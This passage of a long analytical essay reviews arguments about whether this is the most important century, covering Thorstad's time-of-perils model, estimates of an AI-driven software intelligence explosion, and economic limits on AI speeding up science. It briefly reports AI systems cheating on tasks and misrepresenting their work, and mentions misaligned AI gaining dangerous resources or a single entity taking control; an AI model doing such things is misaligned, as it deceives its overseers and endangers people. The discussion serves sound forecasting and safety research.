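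MacAskill objects that facts of this kind don't pick out *this* century. He considers rapid growth the strongest reason to think our time is special, since the atoms calculation rules out another 10,000 years of it. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the roughly 10,000 years around us. But spread evenly over those 100 centuries, 10% comes to only 1 in 1,000 for each. Growth can also make a time less influential, because long-term plans are harder to make when the world is changing quickly.

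He makes a similar point about our living on a single planet. One disaster could kill everyone, and a message can reach almost anyone immediately, which might give individuals unusual power over civilisation. But we could remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Every century is the first of its kind in some respect, and a fact supports the hypothesis only to the extent that it makes this century more likely to be decisive than later ones.

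Karnofsky's and MacAskill's priors are surprisingly close. Karnofsky's one in 1,000 matches the figure implied by MacAskill's argument about growth, and is at the bottom of the range MacAskill gave in 2019. Raising that prior to 15–30% would require a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430, which is a lot to expect from informal arguments but far less than 10 million. Even a Bayes factor of 100, the limit in MacAskill's 2019 argument, would raise one in 1,000 to about 9%.

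One of Karnofsky's facts applies more specifically to this century. People have been trying to build AI for well under a century, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort up to that point. He cites a report that estimated the chance of AGI using only the length and scale of that effort and its lack of success so far. The estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. This is evidence about when AGI will arrive, but not about whether its arrival would decide anything permanently.

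More generally, Karnofsky also distrusts any reasoning that would reliably convince people living in the most important century that they aren't, since presumably somebody will live in it. MacAskill could reply that a rule is good if it gives the wrong answer for one century and the right answer for thousands of others. But the wrong answer would come in the century where it did the most harm. That is a reason to take precautions even at a fairly low probability, though it doesn't raise the probability.

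### High risk now is not enough

Many people who agree with Parfit do so because they think the risk of catastrophe is very high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such pessimism doesn't by itself make reducing the risk enormously valuable. He sets out the mathematics in a longer paper, *High risk, low reward*.

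Suppose that every century we survive is worth *v*, and that each has the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving it rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *f* × *v*. The gain doesn't depend on *r* because a higher risk makes the reduction more likely to save us this century, but also makes us more likely to go extinct soon afterwards. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth half a century's value, the same as halving a 2% risk.

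The result changes if we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view risk is high now but will drop to a low level if we survive. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% per century for as long as the perils last:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
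| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The value is very large only in the bottom left of the table, where the danger is short and nearly complete safety follows. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, a person should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

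Anyone who calls this the decisive century because it is dangerous also needs a reason to expect later centuries to be far safer, even though later technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and doubts that familiar improvements are large enough to make later centuries that much safer. For instance, if the whole world acted as one country, its government would care about at most twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population.

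An economic version of the hope is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on clean air. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which this spending eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear new technologies. He also objects that safety technologies can bring their own dangers, since a system built to push asteroids away from Earth could be used to push one towards it.

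Thorstad concludes that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. He leaves aside whether AI could end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. That outcome is close to the lock-in that Karnofsky's more ambitious meaning depends on, so the time of perils adds little support for his hypothesis beyond what already comes from AI.

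### What MacAskill thinks now

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said his earlier scepticism came from an "outside view", which starts from how unlikely it is to live at a crucial moment and expects broad trends to continue. An "inside view" instead starts from the details of how something works. He had been informally comparing the two views' predictions for several years and thought the inside view had done better on the spread of COVID-19, the timing of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He now took seriously the chance of human-level AI within three to five years.

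He also gave the kind of reason he had earlier demanded, one based on facts about this time in particular. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring an unusually large share of all progress towards AGI.

The track record provides weaker support than this argument does. MacAskill said he wished he had kept score more formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, don't share many of his current views. The successes he listed were also predictions about trends over a few years. They are good evidence that some people can foresee rapid technological change, but only slight evidence that anyone can tell which changes will still matter in a million years.

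His advice on spending and saving has changed too. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and that people should prepare now for new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and races to claim resources in space. This work retains a version of the inductive argument, with advanced AI as the better-informed successors. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that we can leave many of the problems to advanced AI, but not all, since some will need decisions before it can help.

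How quickly to spend is an open question even for people who expect AGI soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the institute where MacAskill now works, recommends weighing the probability of each arrival date against how much good the resources could do if AGI arrived then. This is the same choice between spending and saving as before, but over years instead of centuries.

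## Could automated AI research speed up AI itself?

AI research could create a feedback loop like the one in Karnofsky's Duplicator, but without people. AI systems that can do AI research would make AI more capable or cheaper to run, and the improved systems would then work on the next improvement.

The speed of this loop depends on what the systems improve. Better hardware takes years because companies have to build the chip factories. Better software (the algorithms, data and training methods behind a model) can run on chips a company already has, so the company can use it for research almost immediately. Most of the debate is therefore about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

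A weak form of the loop already exists. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. But the loop need not lead to an intelligence explosion if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. This is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

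### The condition for acceleration

Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much AI can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

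While humans do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to *S*, the equation becomes:

d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *S*^(1+λ−β), where *k* is another constant

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate of software, *k* × *S*^(λ−β). This rate rises with *S* only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* = λ/β being greater than 1. Here *r* is the returns to research effort, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

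These examples assume β = 1. If *r* is 1.4, each doubling of software takes 24% less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so AI keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

Treating labour as proportional to software is easy to justify when the improvements reduce the computing power AI needs. If each AI researcher needs half as much, a company can run twice as many. It is harder to justify when the improvements make AI more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one could replace.

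### How much AI research is already automated?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings together much of the recent evidence. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Coding is only part of research, so a more informative measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. To calculate it, Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, as Tadepalli (2026) describes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

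AI can also work for longer without help. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and they now complete tasks that take hours or days. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Chan and colleagues estimate from its data that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will handle projects that take an expert several months.

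AI still has weaknesses that matter for research. Systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Systems that score well on benchmarks also don't always speed up real projects. AI research is still a likely candidate for early automation, because most of it is done on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than they know anyone else's.

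Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself yet. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, so that 4.5 points would roughly double it and allow the next doubling of efficiency. They find that each point has raised productivity by only about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency yields about one and a half times as much research, and the loop would die away if companies stopped adding chips and staff.

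The 9% is a rough estimate, and the true figure is probably rising. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic put the multiple for its Claude Mythos Preview model at about four. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Fully automating AI research would be a much larger change. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to attempt a human's day of work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI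 would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

### Estimates of *r*

Most kinds of research, including AI research, have needed more and more people to keep up a steady rate of progress. Whether automation would speed up AI therefore depends on whether the automated workforce would grow fast enough to compensate.

The main estimates come from Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared the rate of software progress in three subfields with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of *r* run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models at the top. The 90% intervals are wide:

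| Subfield | 90% interval for *r* |
| --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

An earlier estimate for computer chess, which Tadepalli lists for comparison, is 0.83.

Chan and colleagues use the averages for the three subfields (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They start from the present rate, at which better software halves the computing power needed to train a given model about every 4.5 months. Each further doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

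This calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. It also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not only their ratio. Whitfill and Wu follow the usual practice of capping λ at 1, since adding researchers should not make each of them more productive. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the calculation gives about 23 months. However, it starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speedup from adding millions of researchers.

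The bigger problem is the quality of the data. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers in one subfield misses ideas from others. For example, the design behind modern language models borrows an important component from computer vision. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, because nobody has a good yearly measure. When they measure inputs by OpenAI's spending and staff numbers instead of papers, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold rather than above it.

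The direction of some biases is easier to determine. Software improved while computing power was growing very fast, and some of the best ideas only help in very large models. If researchers credit software with gains that needed more chips, they overestimate what software could do alone. But most estimates cover only the first stage of training, and including later improvements, such as better use of tools, would raise *r*.

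### Would the researchers run out of experiments?

The equation above leaves out computing power ("compute") for experiments. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which adding researchers always helps, but helps less when compute stays fixed, and compute contributes about two thirds of research output, in line with its share of spending. The effective value of *r* is then a third of the original estimate. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to 0.4 to 0.63, which is too low to sustain the loop in any subfield. This result gets far less attention than the higher figures, although both come from the same authors.

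A different assumption about how labour and compute combine can reverse the answer. Whitfill and Wu tried to find the right assumption by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. An elasticity above 1 means that one input can readily replace the other.

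They got opposite answers depending on what they counted as the second input:

| | Total research compute | Experiments near the size of the largest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10, indistinguishable from zero |
| Can more researchers make up for a fixed supply? | yes | almost not at all |
| Condition for an explosion | *r* above 1 | ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

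The difference arises because the price of compute fell each year, but the largest models grew quickly enough that experiments near their size still became more expensive.

If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the first column applies and an explosion is plausible. If they have to test ideas near full scale, the second column applies. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of full-scale experiments is also fixed, however many AI researchers there are. The second column's condition for an explosion, that ideas get easier to find as software improves, is also very demanding. If it held, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, and they haven't.

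There is some evidence for each view. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. But some methods that look unimportant in small models make a large difference in big ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need and could keep doing so. That helps with experiments of a fixed size but not with full-scale ones, because the same algorithms go into the largest models. A company that uses all its gains to train better models can still run only as many full-scale tests as before.

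The estimates can't settle the matter. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Under that assumption, no company's supply of full-scale experiments ever changes, which is a problem for an estimate of how companies trade off those experiments against staff. They acknowledge that the second figure could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

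Software progress might also accelerate a great deal before a bottleneck limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a standard formula in which labour and compute are only mildly hard to substitute for each other. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days, so AI could change a great deal before the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down again.

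Ho and Whitfill recommend running experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. AI companies are best placed to do this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Data and training time

Models also need training data, and after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well because a system can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improved. It works less well in biology, where feedback from the physical world is slower and more expensive.

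A large training run can also take three months or more, but at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take five weeks. Companies would need to make runs much shorter or keep improving the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but have no direct evidence of how far either can go.

Toby Ord examines this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the loop once. Capability can approach infinity on a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, an assumption built into the usual economic equations. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Since real AI will run into physical limits, this is a better guide to what an explosion might look like.

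### More AI researchers, or better ones?

The simple equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

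Suppose AI becomes more efficient but can still do only half of all research tasks. It could do its half almost instantly, but research would still have to wait for humans to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, even infinitely fast AI would raise total research output only about sixfold.

Now suppose AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. It learns to do one task after another, but the chips can do no more total work than before, so the company spreads its AI labour more thinly. The workforce never grows, and ideas keep getting harder to find. More efficient AI would enlarge the workforce, as population growth did in the long acceleration before 1800.

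Efficiency and capability each have their own *r*, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides yearly growth in efficiency by yearly growth in research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's measure of task length with the spread of lengths across 96 tasks. By this method, each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. The resulting *r* is 3.45.

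So efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and found an explosion in 49% of cases. That figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover a small and inconsistent set of published estimates. A more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

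The 49% estimate comes from a model that leaves out compute for experiments, the most serious bottleneck discussed above. The model also assumes that some tasks always need a human, and it treats AI with better judgement than any human as merely more efficient. Dropping these two assumptions could make an explosion more likely.

Chan and colleagues also consider tasks that are hard to automate. They cite theoretical work by Davidson and three economists, who found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody yet knows which parts of AI research will be hardest to automate.

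### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) finds little support for the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He is willing to assume that AI could reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that rapid and sustained growth would follow.

He offers five reasons for doubt: a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits eventually stop every kind of rapid growth, and intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the resources that go into it.

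Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find is the computer chip. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies hugely increased their research spending while research productivity fell by a factor of 18. He sees no reason why automated researchers would escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

That is a good reason to expect a large β, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. The chip industry had to find its extra researchers elsewhere, while an automated AI industry would get them from its own progress. Davidson essentially replies to the sceptics that research labour can grow faster than research difficulty. In that case progress accelerates even though every doubling of software takes more work than the last. Thorstad's evidence would be decisive only if he could show that difficulty grows faster, and no one can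 currently show which of the two does.

On bottlenecks, he points out that if nine tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. That is right when the steps must happen in fixed proportions, but research is probably more flexible, since people can move to the remaining tasks and find ways to need less of them. In Tadepalli's model, automating nine tenths of tasks raises the ceiling tenfold if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, but more than 300-fold under the central assumption. Neither figure comes from direct measurements of AI research.

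Thorstad's evidence for slow growth in intelligence comes from chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each, exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. The objection is stronger against claims about "intelligence" in general, which has no agreed unit, than against claims about how much research a company can do for a given cost.

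Thorstad is more convincing about the arguments he set out to criticise. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines, and supported this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. One example from the beginning of computing can't show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of improvement. In Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks the developments Bostrom expects, such as training AI on more text, are plausible but much too modest to sustain such growth.

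Davidson and a co-author answer Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They defend both a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, arguing that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also give a mathematical model of when the stronger growth would occur.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that two copies of an AI are not like two researchers, because they have the same training and the same blind spots. The co-author replied by imagining copies of Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. The copies could learn different things and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring new people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed for a few copies, but thought a company of only Avas would become "a literal groupthink factory". If the reader is right, λ falls as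 the workforce grows, and estimates based on a varied human workforce are too optimistic.

A later assessment, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable", but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities by enough to matter for safety. This distinction seems right, because Thorstad's objections are strong against growth through many orders of magnitude but much weaker against the tenfold acceleration that Chan et al. calculate, which needs only about nine doublings of efficiency.

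### From better AI to a changed world

A software explosion would bring very capable AI sooner, but that AI might not be equally good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are necessary for the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A company could have AI that rewrites training code better than any human and still see only ordinary progress in AI for medicine or construction, particularly if those fields lack data or quick ways to check an answer.

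The acceleration might also come in spurts. If AI helps with only some parts of model training, the other parts will eventually limit progress. Code that already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

Fast automation of AI research would mainly affect the timing in Karnofsky's argument. PASTA that does a scientist's desk work would arrive sooner, but there would be less effect on when PASTA that also does hands-on laboratory work arrives.

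The hypothesis could be true even without an explosion. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and even if *r* is below 1, AI can keep improving as long as companies pay for more compute. Transformative AI might then still arrive this century, but with more warning.

Chan and his co-authors want governments to prepare now for a possible explosion. But they accept that even AI better than humans in every field might not speed up technology much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need specialised materials, and both would have to comply with regulations.

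## Would AI speed up the rest of science and technology?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up science and technology by a factor of ten or more soon after it matches human researchers, so that a decade would bring at least as much technological progress as a century at the recent rate. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb would explode about 200 days later. People would not think or learn any faster, so they would live through the century as if awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

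The decade starts when AI matches human researchers, or perhaps a few years later, because extra research takes time to turn into new technology. So the claim is about what happens soon after transformative AI, and it could be true even if AI doesn't match human researchers for a long time.

### How much research could AI do?

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work remotely. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's grows much faster because companies can run about 25 times as many copies of a model each year, as the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI's effort matches that of humans, it accounts for most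 of the growth in the total.

More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. Their equation has the same form as the one for software. If *A* is the level of technology and *S* is now research effort, technology grows at a rate proportional to *S*^λ × *A*^(−β). They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

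For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with rising difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over the ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI doesn't accelerate its own development, yet effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. The equation then gives more than 300 years of progress.

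The margin is so wide that an AI workforce that only doubled every year would be enough. The link between research effort and progress is much less certain. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume instead that each additional researcher has to take on work that is harder to do in parallel with everyone else's. A 10 million-fold increase in effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They accept that under this assumption "the case no longer seems clear".

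They credit the point to the economist Phil Trammell, who has since developed it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). His example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Better tools for dividing up work, such as accurate simulators or well-coordinated teams of AI agents, would raise this limit. If the tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the limit never matters. If they improve much more slowly, automation raises the rate of progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is likely, but hardly anyone has studied how fast such tools improve.

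Dario Amodei made a similar prediction in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, finds this very compelling. Lockwood also quotes Amodei as being open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one.

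Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in such forecasts. His prediction is also bolder than it looks next to MacAskill and Moorhouse's, because he expects the tenfold acceleration in biology and medicine. They expect the largest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in drug development, where experiments are slow. He envisions AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed, though in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) he repeats his earlier caveat that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

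### The last 1%

Karnofsky considered this kind of limit the weakest point in his series. "Automating 'almost everything' could be very different from automating everything," he wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"*. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. The 1% of the work that AI couldn't do quickly might hold back the other 99%. He added that experts who forecast when machines will do every task may be picturing machines that can do almost every task, which could have far less impact.

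Suppose a fraction *f* of a project's time can't be shortened, and the rest goes *k* times as fast. The whole project then goes 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times as fast. However large *k* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/*f*.

| Share of time that can't be shortened | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
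| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Even with 1% of the work impossible to speed up, a century of progress could fit into a decade if the rest went 11 times as fast. If 10% can't be sped up, the century of progress would take more than a decade however fast the rest went. Karnofsky's claim that 100,000 years of progress could take ten years requires a 10,000-fold speedup, which is possible only if less than 0.01% of the work can't be sped up.

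How much slow steps limit the speedup depends on their share of the total time, not their share of the tasks. A clinical trial might be one of a hundred tasks and still take most of the time. That share can fall if researchers find ways to do without the slow step.

Karnofsky accepts that the objection is "about right as stated" and that he has not shown how AI could automate every step. He replies that AI might not have to automate all of science. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Each of these would help make more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could all grow explosively while other fields lagged behind. Misaligned AI might then gain access to dangerous amounts of all three. To create digital people, AI would also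 have to make rapid progress in neuroscience.

The reply makes the problem smaller, because technologies such as solar panels don't need clinical trials. But it also makes the argument depend more on automating production than on automating research. A review by Trammell and Korinek suggests that this is the right emphasis. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. If they are right, whether robots can build more robots without human help matters more than whether robot designs improve.

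### Weak links

Economists describe the same problem with the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks rather than between researchers and chips. When it is below 1, the slowest tasks, which the economist Charles Jones calls weak links, limit the overall rate of progress. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the rubber seal, or O-ring, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones's favourite example is that desktop computers are now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive.

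*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much output would rise if AI could do certain tasks in unlimited quantities for free. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output rises to (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level. Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2% of US output, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

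| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by only about 18%. This calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so people freed from cognitive work contribute nothing elsewhere. If all the freed labour and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, the gain would be nearly 80%, but it would still be a one-time increase in output, not a lasting increase in growth.

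In the same formula, the most important assumption behind a century of progress in a decade is the elasticity, which measures how well more thinking can compensate for a lack of laboratories and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for the laboratories and equipment that thinking can't replace, which make up about 30% of research spending. But they assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so enough thinking can always compensate for a fixed number of laboratories. Allowing for laboratories in this way raises the AI effort they require from hundreds of times the starting level to thousands. They generously allow for 10,000, which their projections still easily exceed. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI would make technology advance only about 2.5 times as fast for as long as the laboratories stayed the same. A tenfold acceleration would need an elasticity above about 0.7.

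MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that laboratories would change too. Companies would have strong reasons to build more of them, people could run experiments under the direction of AI, and robots could later take over. AI could also plan each experiment very carefully, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. These are good reasons to expect the limit on progress to rise. But the speed of progress would then depend on how fast people and robots can build and run laboratories, so the growth in AI's thinking would not be enough to determine it.

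They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine stood still, advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology might add up to a century's worth of progress. Weak links make this doubtful, because when a sector becomes very productive, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so it counts for less in the average. Farming now produces less than 1% of US output because it became so efficient and people wanted only so much food. Economists call the resulting drag from slowly improving sectors Baumol's cost disease.

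In a 2019 paper that much later work builds on, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied whether automating invention itself could overcome this. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains that they found growth accelerates rapidly if machines can take over invention completely, but remains steady if people still have to do some sufficiently important parts. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example of such a part: computers can invert matrices at great speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

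Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly automation has happened and projected it forward. They find that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from giving more tasks to the machines. In their projections, automation also produces ideas that make further automation possible.

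If automation follows the historical pattern for business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

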